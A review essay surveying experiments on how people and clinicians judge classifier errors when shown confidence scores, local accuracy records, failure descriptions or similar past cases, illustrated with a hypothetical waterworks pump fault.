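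*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) compared warnings about novel inputs with warnings about ordinary errors. The researchers gave 130 people grids of 15 animal pictures, each labeled by a model that could recognize only cats and dogs. A green border marked high confidence and a yellow one low confidence. Participants had 18 seconds per grid to correct wrong labels, and lost money for each one that remained.

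Every grid had five wrong labels, all with yellow borders. For half the participants, the mislabelled animals were cats and dogs that the model had mixed up. For the others, they were squirrels and other small mammals, which the model had never learned to recognise.

| Where the errors were | Errors corrected per grid, out of 5 | Average time per correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 4.57 | 9.6 seconds |
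| Animals outside the model's categories | 4.25 | 9.1 seconds |

People who saw the unfamiliar animals worked faster but corrected slightly fewer errors. They also said they better understood how the model worked. Harris and colleagues suggest that the reliable warnings made this group complacent, though they add that the small difference may be due to chance. Both groups saw warnings, so the comparison does not measure how much a warning helps.

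The borders were also a perfect guide to the errors, which all had yellow borders. At the waterworks, the faulty readings would all have green ones. In earlier experiments that Harris and colleagues summarise, people did worst with a model that was often wrong but always confident. *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* describes a similar result. Its 130 participants checked sorted images better when the model's confidence tracked its accuracy than when that confidence was always high.

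### The model's record on similar cases

A reviewer might also want to know how the model has done on similar cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* by asking 272 people whether individuals in California earned more or less than $80,000 a year. All the cases came from ordinary census data.

One group worked without AI. The other four saw the model's answer, in one of these forms:

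- the answer alone
- the answer, after a notice that the model was right 80% of the time
- the answer with the model's confidence in it
- the answer with the overall 80% figure and the model's "accuracy for similar individuals"

Participants practised on 10 cases and then judged 40, with feedback after each one. The model was wrong on 8 of the 40. Four were overconfident errors, where the model's confidence and its accuracy for similar individuals were both above 80%. On the other four, both figures were below 80%, so the display gave some reason for doubt.

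To calculate the accuracy for similar individuals, the researchers had to define who counted as similar. In the model's training data, they replaced each person's income with a label for whether the model had predicted it correctly. The model had predicted 90% of these incomes correctly, so they balanced the data to contain equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. They then trained a decision tree, a branching series of questions about traits such as age and education, to predict which of the model's answers were wrong.

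The tree sorts people into groups, called leaves, by their answers to these questions. People in the same leaf count as similar, and the display shows how often the original model was right about them, such as 82.5% of the time. The tree groups people by details that help predict the model's mistakes, so two people in the same leaf might otherwise have little in common. The grouping was also rough, since even after tuning, the tree was right only 66% of the time about whether the model had made a mistake.

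People without AI got 78.0% of the cases right, and those who saw only the model's answer got 79.0%. Adding the overall accuracy figure made little difference (79.6%). The group that saw confidence got 82.5%, and the group that saw the local record got 81.5%. Both did significantly better than the group without AI, but comparisons with that group are less reliable because the researchers recruited it separately.

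The picture is less favourable for confident errors. Behzad and colleagues report their effects as log-odds, and raising e to that power gives a ratio of odds. Odds are the number of acceptances for each rejection, so accepting 80% of answers means odds of 4. For overconfident errors, the log-odds were 1.026 higher with confidence than with the answer alone, and 0.632 higher with the local record:

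exp(1.026) ≈ 2.8

exp(0.632) ≈ 1.9

Showing people the model's confidence multiplied their odds of accepting an overconfident error by about 2.8, and showing them its local record multiplied those odds by 1.9. The difference between the two aids was not statistically significant.

When the figures indicated that the model might be wrong, showing confidence cut the odds of accepting an error to about 0.61 of their previous level (exp(−0.498)), and showing the local record cut them to about 0.55 (exp(−0.595)).

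The published coefficients can also be used to estimate acceptance rates. The table shows these estimates for a 37-year-old, the average age, who got eight of the ten practice cases right.

| Shown with the model's answer | Overconfident errors accepted | Errors with doubt signalled accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 61% | 93% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 69% | 95% |
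| Confidence | 94% | 49% | 97% |
| Local record | 91% | 47% | 97% |

On these estimates, this person would reject about 2.2 of the eight errors when shown only the answer, 2.3 when also shown the model's confidence, and 2.5 with the local record. The aids mostly changed which errors people caught rather than how many. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from accepting about one more of the 32 right answers.

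The first row also shows that overconfident errors were harder to catch even when people saw no confidence figure. As in the census experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the people and the model may have struggled with the same cases. There were only four overconfident errors, so the result may depend heavily on those cases.

Members of the same team later drew a stronger conclusion from a 272-person study with the same five-way comparison. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend local records for medical decision support and call them "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident".

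The 2025 tables do not support that description. In them, people accepted overconfident errors significantly more often when shown the local record than when shown the answer alone. The record may have done less harm than the confidence display, but that difference could be due to chance. The article's other claim, that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions, fits the tables well.

The researchers also chose cases so that confidence and the local record were always on the same side of 80%. As a result, no participant saw a confident answer beside a poor record, such as "97% confident, right in 12 of 20 similar cases". A local record should be most useful in that situation, so a future experiment would need to include such conflicts to find out whether people act on them.

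### Descriptions of where a model fails

Developers may already know some of a model's weak spots and can describe them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. The AI's answers were scripted, and the cases came from ordinary data sets.

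Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 general cases, but on only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. In the review task, the weak groups were reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Some participants saw a note on these ten cases, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers left the other cases unmarked because people tend to ignore constant alerts.

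People with the AI and the descriptions did better than people without AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate on their own. On birds, they also did better than the AI alone. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher on any task than that of people who had the AI without descriptions.

The descriptions clearly helped people catch errors in one of the six weak groups, where the AI confused two kinds of woodpecker. People who saw the AI's answers without a description often accepted these errors. Those who also saw the description did significantly better, about as well as people working without AI.

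In the review task, knowing that the model was unreliable may not have been enough. Each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone told that the AI was 20% accurate on a group could have got 80% of that group right by reversing its answers. Yet the descriptions made no significant difference to accuracy on either weak group. Cabrera and colleagues think people may not have known whether to override the AI when they had no good way to judge the review themselves. An operator who can open the pump and look at the seal can make better use of a warning.

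Cabrera and colleagues found a more consistent effect on cases without a description, where people seemed to rely more on the AI. That extra reliance is useful if developers have described all the main weaknesses. But if a fault is new, the missing description could act like a green border or a blue box and encourage the operator to accept a confident error.

People can also decide in advance which kinds of case to leave to a model. Lai and colleagues asked 240 online workers to write keyword rules for moderating comments. When the model judged a comment toxic, the system would act on that judgement only if the comment contained one of their keywords. The workers could search the comments and, in some versions, see the model's predictions, but they did not have the right answers.

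With a model trained on the same kind of comments, these rules led to more precise decisions than either the model or keywords alone. With a model trained on different comments, the rules still improved its precision, but acting on the keywords alone worked better. Lai and colleagues had expected trustworthy areas to be harder to find for a model working on unfamiliar data. The workers in their study could look through the new comments first, which an operator cannot do for a fault that has not happened yet.

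### When no past case is similar

A model's record on similar cases is a fraction, k / n, where n is the number of similar past cases and k is the number the model got right. The fraction is undefined when n is zero and unreliable when n is very small. For example, a model that is right only 37% of the time on some kind of case has about a 5% chance of getting three such cases right in a row, which would appear as a perfect record.

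*To Err Is AI!* (2024) warns more broadly that feedback about a model's performance on one data set becomes unreliable when the inputs come from elsewhere.

Software may display an accuracy figure for similar cases even when there are none. A decision tree like the one Behzad and colleagues built puts every new case in some leaf. A tree trained on the waterworks' records would not learn to split cases by pressure, so the leaking pump would land in a leaf with healthy pumps that had the same vibration and temperature. If the model had been right on 99% of the readings in that leaf, the operator would see "right in 99% of similar cases" beside "continue, 97%". The 99% would look like independent support for the model's advice, although both figures came from records that contained no leaks.

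The display could instead show how many similar cases it found and how close they were, and say "no similar readings on record" when it found none. But that message would not appear for the leaking pump if the software compared collapsed embeddings, because healthy pumps would look like perfect matches.

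## Experiments that show reviewers similar past cases

Software can show reviewers the past cases behind an accuracy figure such as "right in 99% of similar cases". The operator at the waterworks would then see "continue, 97%" beside a few earlier readings and what happened to each pump, and could judge how similar those cases are to the current one. Most of the experiments on this aid used ordinary images, and a few used images altered or picked to fool the model. None tested people on a kind of case that was entirely missing from the model's training data.

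### How software finds a precedent

Before the system goes into use, engineers run every stored case through the model and save its embedding together with the outcome. When a new case arrives, the software

1. computes the new case's embedding, z
2. measures the distance from z to each stored embedding zᵢ
3. sorts the stored cases by distance
4. displays the closest few, with their outcomes.

The usual distance is the straight-line one:

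d(z, zᵢ) = √( Σⱼ (zⱼ − zᵢⱼ)² )

where j runs over the numbers in the embedding. Some systems use cosine distance instead, which compares only the directions of the two embeddings and ignores their lengths.

Designers also decide which cases to search. Many image systems search only the class the model predicted. Every case on the screen then has the predicted label, even when the prediction is wrong, so the reviewer can judge the prediction only by how closely the cases resemble the new one.

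Suppose the leaking pump sends its reading of 1.0 mm/s, 3.5 bar and 40 °C, and the archive contains the three readings below. To put the sensors on one scale, the software divides each difference between the new and archived readings by that sensor's usual variation among healthy pumps (0.2 mm/s, 0.1 bar or 5 °C).

| Stored reading | Vibration (mm/s) | Pressure (bar) | Temperature (°C) | Outcome | Distance in the model's embedding | Distance on all three sensors |
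|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5.0 | 40 | Healthy | 0 | 15.0 |
| B | 1.1 | 5.0 | 41 | Healthy | 0.5 | 15.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 5.0 | 55 | Bearing failed | 15.3 | 21.4 |

The model's embedding has collapsed and no longer contains pressure, so reading A looks like a perfect match. The operator sees "continue, 97%" above two past cases of healthy pumps. The same embedding produced the 97% and selected the cases, so one misplaced reading makes both misleading. The cases still seem to be independent support because they are real events with known outcomes.

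A precedent can accurately describe how the model works and still support the error. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose a measure called sufficiency, which is how often the model gives the same prediction for the cases an explanation covers. If "contains a zebra" explains why a model labelled one photograph as savannah, other photographs with zebras should get that label too. Reading A scores very well as an explanation for the leaking pump because the model recommends "continue" for both. Sufficiency compares the model's predictions only with each other, not with what happened to the pumps.

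### Showing the distance, or saying there is no precedent

The display could include the distance to each precedent, so that the operator can see when the match is poor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses this kind of distance as a novelty score, flagging a new image if the distance to its k-th nearest training image passes a threshold. Unlike the class-centre method that Park and colleagues used in their health apps, this method does not assume that each class has a bell-shaped distribution in the embedding. Because it uses the k-th neighbour rather than the nearest one, a single stray record cannot make a strange case look familiar.

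Dasgupta and colleagues give two possible rules for when a stored case p is a fair precedent for a new case x. One accepts p if it is the nearest stored case, so every new case has a precedent, however remote. The other requires

d(x, p) < τ

for some chosen distance τ. If no stored case is that close, the software can say "no close precedent".

If τ is 3 and all three sensors are used, none of the readings in the table qualifies, so the operator would see that message beside the leaking pump. In the model's own embedding, reading A would still qualify, and displaying its distance of zero would make the false match more convincing.

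It is also unclear how people would respond to the message. The main experiments below always displayed some neighbours, however poor the match.

### Searching with a second embedding

Yang and colleagues detected novel images with a second, more broadly trained network, and engineers could use such a network to search for similar past cases. At the waterworks, searching on the three raw readings would be enough. The nearest cases would still be healthy pumps, because the archive contains no leaks, but they would be 15 units away instead of zero. That distance would give the operator a reason to doubt the recommendation, though the operator would still have no example of the fault.

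Raw pixels are a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same thing, so image systems need a learned measure of similarity. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested whether a bird classifier's features were good enough. For each photograph, they took the species the classifier ranked most likely, found the nearest training image of each species, and chose the species whose image was most similar. When similarity was measured with the classifier's features, this method was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the classifier alone. They then trained a separate network to judge whether two photographs showed the same species. Its choices were right 87.7% of the time.

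Features that are good for naming a bird can be poor for comparing it with its lookalikes. But the comparison network started from the classifier's layers and was trained on the same 200 species, so it may not detect a new species. It can also be wrong about strange inputs. When the researchers replaced the second bird photograph with random pixels, the network labeled the pair "same species" 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.7% when they used a random real photograph.

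People may also judge the similarity of cases differently from how a model measures it. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023) describes an embedding trained on class labels and on human judgements of similarity among sets of three examples. In user studies, people found the examples it selected more similar, and it gave them better decision support. Engineers at the waterworks would surely judge 3.5 bar to be unlike 5 bar, but the embedding could learn this from them only if someone thought to ask about such a pair.

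### Neighbours compared with heat maps

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared nearest neighbours with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to the model's answer. In the study, 320 lay users saw photographs with the model's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was right. Depending on their group, they also saw a heat map, three neighbours from the predicted class, or nothing else.

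Half of the participants judged everyday objects and the other half judged dog breeds. The model had labelled a third of the images correctly and a third wrongly. The rest were adversarial images, in which the researchers had slightly changed the pixels so that the model gave a wrong label.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on everyday objects | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
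| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday objects, people did at least as well with neighbours as with any type of map, and significantly better than with two of the types. On dogs, people with neighbours did significantly worse than people who saw only the label and confidence. They also did worse than people with the object map, which a separate program produced without using the classifier.

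Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, far more than the model would get wrong in normal use. Nguyen and colleagues therefore reweighted the results on unaltered photographs to match the usual mix of cases. On dogs, people shown neighbours now had the highest accuracy, at 82.9%. A rule that accepted every label with at least 50% confidence scored 81.1%.

The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning experts on the everyday objects. The six who saw neighbours were 76.7% accurate, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw GradCAM heat maps. These groups are very small, but the difference is in the same direction as for lay users.

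The study also separated errors by the model's confidence, so confident errors can be examined on their own. The figures below are the shares of wrong labels that people rejected on unaltered photographs.

| Model's confidence in the wrong label | Objects, no neighbours | Objects, neighbours | Dogs, no neighbours | Dogs, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 78.6% | 88.6% | 67.0% | 56.0% |
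| 80% or more | 43.2% | 44.8% | 25.9% | 18.8% |

On everyday objects, neighbours helped people reject errors that already looked suspicious because the model's confidence was low, but made almost no difference to confident errors. On dogs, people shown neighbours rejected fewer errors of both kinds. Each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so the differences in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Still, these results give no sign that neighbours solve the problem of confident errors.

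The adversarial images were somewhat closer to novel inputs, although they still showed familiar objects. For everyday objects, people shown neighbours rejected 75.1% of the wrong labels, about 4 points more than people not shown them. For dogs, every added explanation tended to make people accept more wrong labels. The neighbours often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the true one, and lay users could not tell the two apart.

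*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that both examples and heat maps helped people catch an AI's errors, but heat maps helped more. Participants predicted the AI's answers for standard images and for natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The benefits of examples and heat maps were not additive.

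A display of past cases can also include the model's answers to them. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that examples helped people rely on AI appropriately more than feature-based explanations did. The examples were an especially strong warning when the AI had been wrong about both of those shown. With the leaking pump, however, the model had been right about readings A and B, so adding its past answers would only make "continue" look safer.

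### Matching parts of images

Comparing whole images can mislead when two pictures share a background. In one example, a system labelled a picture of an ibex as a parachute because the picture resembled photographs of parachutes against a blue, cloudy sky. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tried to prevent such errors by comparing parts of images.

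Their system first finds the 50 training images most similar overall to the new image. It divides each image into a grid of 49 squares, matches squares in the new image with squares in each training image, and uses the five best pairs to rank the 50 images again. The most common label among the top 20 becomes its answer. Users see up to five of these images, with the matching squares marked.

The researchers tested two versions of part matching on familiar and out-of-distribution images. No people took part in this test.

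| Test images | Standard classifier | Plain neighbours | Matched parts, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.1% | 74.8% | 74.9% and 74.4% |
| Artworks and other renditions | 36.2% | 36.2% | 37.8% and 37.6% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 24.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% and 25.6% |
| Photographs altered to fool classifiers | 5.9% | 7.6% | 8.2% and 8.1% |
| Photographs with a patch that suggests a toaster | 55.0% | 59.3% | 59.4% and 59.9% |

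Comparing inputs with stored images made the system slightly more accurate on all four unfamiliar collections, but it was still wrong on about three-quarters of the sketches. On the toaster images, most of the gain came from using neighbours, and matching parts added little. In smaller tests on other collections, the advantage over the standard classifier was often close to zero. All of these images showed known categories, so the archive always contained examples with the right label, whereas it would contain none for a new pump fault.

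In the user study, 709 people judged whether the labels on ordinary test images were correct, and half of the labels were wrong. The table shows the results for birds and includes the better of the two part-matching versions.

| Display | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 41.2% | 89.9% | 65.5% |
| Plain neighbours | 33.2% | About 96% | 64.8% |
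| Neighbours with matched parts | 53.5% | 86.0% | 69.7% |

The 96% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. Plain neighbours made people more likely to accept labels, whether right or wrong. People could still tell right labels from wrong ones at least as well, since d′ was about 1.35 with plain neighbours, 1.05 with none and 1.17 with matched parts. But when half of the labels are wrong, accepting labels too readily means missing many errors.

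The marked squares themselves seem to have helped. Accuracy on birds was 69.7% with the marks and 65.7% when the researchers showed the same part-matched neighbours without them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people became more doubtful when they saw the system matching patches of background. They also found that part matching selected more varied images, which gave people more evidence against a wrong label.

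On everyday objects, the people who saw no neighbours were the most accurate, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for those who saw plain neighbours. This is the opposite of the 2021 result. However, each group in the 2022 study worked with a different classifier and saw different images, so the displays may not explain the whole difference on either birds or objects.

### Neighbours from rival species

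The PCNN study, from some of the same researchers, changed which class the neighbours came from. PCNN, short for probable-class nearest neighbours, displays the nearest image from each of the five species to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of an elegant tern as a Caspian tern. Five photographs of Caspian terns will all look like the bird in question, so a person who has never seen an elegant tern has no reason to doubt the label. Photographs of several kinds of tern would let them see that another species matches better.

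Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 60 lay users. Of these, 33 saw five neighbours from the predicted species, and the other 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five most likely species. Each person judged whether the model's labels for 30 ordinary bird photographs were right. Roughly half of the labels were wrong.

| Neighbours shown | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
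| Predicted species only | 22.3% | 91.0% |
| Five likeliest species | 49.3% | 79.8% |

When the display included rival species, people caught more than twice as many errors but also rejected more than twice as many correct labels. Much of the change came from a greater readiness to reject labels (the criterion c fell from 1.05 to 0.43). People also became somewhat better at telling correct labels from wrong ones (d′ rose from 0.58 to 0.82).

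Overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6%. About two of those ten points arose because 53% of the labels in the first group were wrong, compared with 50% in the second. If exactly half the labels had been wrong in each group, accuracy would have been 56.6% and 64.5%. The study had no group without neighbours, so it cannot show whether either display is better than none. It also did not report confident errors separately.

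*Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, a later presentation by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, adds a test on dog breeds, where neighbours from rival classes raised accuracy from 63.6% to 69.2%. It describes neighbours from the predicted class alone as "deceptively convincing".

The method works best when the right answer is one of the classes shown. For the bird classifier, the true species was among the five it ranked most likely 97.5% of the time. A species the model had never learned would not be on the list, though a careful user might notice that none of the five birds matched.

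For the leaking pump, the rival class is "stop", and its nearest example is reading C, from a hot, shaking pump with a failed bearing. Compared with that pump, the leaking one looks healthy. The operator would reject "continue" only if they noticed that the pumps in both examples ran at 5.0 bar and this one is at 3.5.

### What the extra rejections cost

Whether rival-class neighbours are worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong and how much each mistake costs. Let e be the model's error rate, M the cost of a missed error and N the cost of a needless rejection. Compared with neighbours from the predicted class alone, rival-class neighbours catch an extra 27.0% of the wrong answers and reject an extra 11.2% of the right ones. They pay when

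0.270 × e × M > 0.112 × (1 − e) × N

If a missed error and a needless rejection are equally harmful, this requires an error rate above about 29%. At an error rate of 10%, a missed error must be about 3.7 times as harmful as a needless rejection. At the waterworks, where 3% of recommendations are wrong, it must be about 13 times as harmful.

Here is what the 10% error rate would mean for 1,000 recommendations:

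| Policy | Errors missed | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Neighbours from the predicted class | 78 | 81 | 159 |
| Neighbours from rival classes | 51 | 182 | 233 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the organisation would do better to accept every answer than to use reviewers with either display. However, the reviewers were lay users judging birds they did not know, and experts might reject far fewer right answers.

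The calculation assumes that people behave the same at other error rates. About half of the labels in the experiment were wrong, and people who rarely see errors may become less suspicious. They might catch fewer errors and reject fewer right answers. The break-even points would stay the same if both differences shrank by the same proportion, but no result in the study shows that they would.

### Typical examples instead of the nearest ones

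A better choice of neighbours may avoid some of these needless rejections. When a model misreads a handwritten digit, the nearest examples from the predicted class are often badly written and look like the misread digit, which makes the error seem reasonable. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) instead show typical members of the predicted class.

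Their method first finds the regions of an image that matter most for recognising each class. It builds a prototype P for the class by taking the median of each pixel across the training images. It then scores each candidate image N by how far it differs from the prototype in those regions:

L = ρ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

Each Mᵢ is a mask that keeps one important region and blanks out the rest, ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel, and ρ is a weight, set to 1 in the study. The user sees the three images with the lowest scores. The new image affects this score only through its predicted class, so the method selects typical examples more than images similar to the new one.

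Ford and Keane tested the use of similar past cases with 98 English speakers, who judged a model's readings of digits in Kannada, an Indian script. The test had 36 digits from classes that the model often confused, and the model had misread half of them.

| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong labels (1 to 5, higher means more correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right labels | 4.35 | 4.33 |
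| Share of judgements that were accurate | 65% | 70% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

People doubted wrong labels more without doubting right ones more, which did not happen with the rival-class display. They were also faster, and their trust in the system and satisfaction with it did not change significantly.

The gain is modest and was measured on a single dataset of clean, centred digits. A median image is recognisable for digits but would be a blur for a thousand photographs of dogs. The experiment also used familiar digits that the model had misclassified, and included no kinds of symbol that were missing from its training data.

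For the pump, a typical healthy reading would be much like reading A. Showing it could help only if the display included the pressure, so that the operator could compare 5.0 bar with 3.5 bar.

### Neighbours can change what people see

Reviewers are most useful when they don't make the same mistakes as the model. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) found that showing people similar past cases, or neighbours, can weaken that independence. In the study, 149 people looked at photographs, mostly of sports, and said whether each was about baseball. They then predicted whether a classifier would label it as baseball, and were shown the classifier's answer.

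The experiment had three rounds of 20 photographs, and the classifier was right on 14 in each round. From the second round on, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours. The researchers found these by reducing the classifier's 4,096-number embeddings to two dimensions and measuring the distances between them.

By the last round, people shown neighbours predicted 14.3 of the classifier's 20 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for people not shown them. The difference was statistically significant, but someone who always predicted that the classifier would be right would have scored 14. Neighbours helped most when they belonged to the class that the classifier chose. When most of them belonged to the other class, people who saw them tended to predict the classifier's answer less accurately than people who didn't.

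The neighbours also affected people's own judgements of the photographs. In the first round, before seeing any neighbours, the group that was later shown them correctly judged whether a photograph was about baseball 98.9% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 92.4% in the second round and was 93.4% in the third, while the other group stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, 99% of people who saw no neighbours were right, compared with 56% of those who did.

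Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose many photographs whose neighbours belonged to the other class, so the effect may be smaller in normal use. But a confident error caused by collapse also has neighbours from the other class. An operator who hears a faint hiss from the seal might dismiss it after seeing two healthy pumps with almost the same vibration and temperature.

The waterworks could have operators record their own judgement of the pump before seeing the past readings. Operators could still change their minds, but a supervisor could see when the past readings had led someone to abandon a correct "stop".

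## Studies of clinicians judging patient cases

Most participants in the experiments described so far were lay people judging things like bird species or strangers' incomes. Clinicians are trained and may have information about a patient that the model lacks, so they might be better at rejecting its confident errors. In the studies below, clinicians judged past patients' cases or ordinary medical images. Some of the wrong advice came from real mistakes by a model, and researchers wrote or altered the rest. None of the studies separately measured how clinicians handled cases unlike the model's training data.

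### Nurses and misleading risk predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past cases from intensive care. Every case displayed the patient's vital signs and lab results. The study compared four set-ups: no AI, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations. Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

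In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article for the website AI Frontiers, the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages are relative to how well participants could tell emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. Suppose that without AI their average concern is 7 for emergency patients and 3 for non-emergency patients, a gap of 4 points. If they lost 96% to 120% of that gap, their average concern for emergency patients would fall to between 2.2 and 3.2, about as low as for non-emergency patients.

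The algorithm's misleading predictions were on cases that nurses did not find difficult on their own. The nurses could therefore have improved on its predictions, unlike the workers in the census experiment by Zhang and colleagues. But when they saw a misleading prediction, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance collapsed even when the explanatory data did not support the prediction. Annotations might have helped by drawing attention to vital signs that contradicted the prediction, but Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "roundly overwhelmed" any effect they had. Annotations without a prediction had an effect similar to that of the predictions, though weaker, so they were not a neutral check on the AI either.

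The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers think the AI changed how the nurses assessed the patient, and that the nurses were not trying less hard or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. If so, telling nurses to be more careful would not help much. The red bar may also be part of the problem, and the annotations might have had more influence if the prediction had been less prominent.

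An average score could hide this. The middle of each range is a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. If 3% of predictions were as misleading as the worst ones and the rest were as good as the best, nurses would still do about 55% better on average (0.97 × 60 − 0.03 × 108), even though the 3% could include emergencies that they rated as safe. The researchers therefore propose two minimum requirements, which TDAI's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) summarises: tests should assess people and AI together, and they should include cases where the AI does badly as well as cases where it does well.

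### Doctors given a wrong diagnosis

Most of the participants in that study were undergraduates, so more experienced clinicians might do better. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who read chest X-rays less often. Each doctor saw eight patients' X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong, and the wrong ones came with plausible findings to support them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some doctors believed it came from an AI and the others believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

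| Response to the two wrong diagnoses | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both | 28% | 17% |
| Rejected one | 44% | 41% |
| Accepted both | 28% | 42% |

On these figures, radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and the other doctors about 62%. Specialist training seems to have helped, but review was still far from reliable. The scoring was generous, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis counted as correct even if the doctor's own alternative was wrong. No group worked without advice, so some doctors might have made the same errors on their own.

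Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical". Two cases per doctor are too few to show that these are lasting traits. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both, which is close to what happened.

The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Wrong advice was especially harmful on X-rays with problems behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss things, because the doctors who most needed help with these X-rays were also the least able to notice that the advice was wrong.

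Other research suggests that long experience does not fully protect clinicians from AI errors. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions for classifying mammograms impaired the performance of radiologists at every level of experience.

Computer aids can harm the best readers more than others. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without a computer aid. The aid was associated with a rise of 1.6 percentage points in the share of relatively easy cancers that the 44 weaker readers caught, and a fall of 14.5 points in the share of difficult cancers that the six best readers caught. If everyone read every mammogram, that amounts to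 about 32 more detections in total among the weaker readers and 13 fewer among the best. The 14.5-point estimate is based on only six readers and 15 cancers, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 26 points.

### Skin lesions: probabilities or similar images

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, compared several ways of showing a model's output to 302 people, most of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Participants first diagnosed each image of a skin lesion without support, choosing from seven diagnoses. They then saw one kind of support and could change their answer.

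| Support | Effect on accuracy | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| Probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar past images with their diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |

In this test, where each diagnosis counted equally, the model alone was right about 77.7% of the time. People who saw its probabilities therefore did about as well as if they had always accepted its top answer.

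The similar images took the most time, and the doctors increasingly ignored them. The display showed 28 images, the four nearest from each of the seven diagnoses. Showing rival classes had helped lay people catch wrong bird labels, but those users had a suggested label to check. This display gave every diagnosis the same space, so the doctors had to work out for themselves which group matched best.

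*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* reports a much better result with a different display of similar images, which raised nine people's average accuracy on skin lesions from 62.2% to 84.9%. The most common diagnosis among the six retrieved images was right 89% of the time. Readers could therefore do well by choosing that diagnosis, which makes the images similar to a recommendation. If the software retrieved the wrong kind of lesion, this approach would lead them to the wrong answer.

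In a second experiment with 155 people, Tschandl and colleagues tested faulty advice. For some images, they rearranged the model's probabilities so that its top answer was a random wrong diagnosis. Normal advice raised the median participant's accuracy by 9.5 points, while faulty advice lowered it by 6.3 points compared with the same person's first answers. The faulty advice affected people at all levels of experience.

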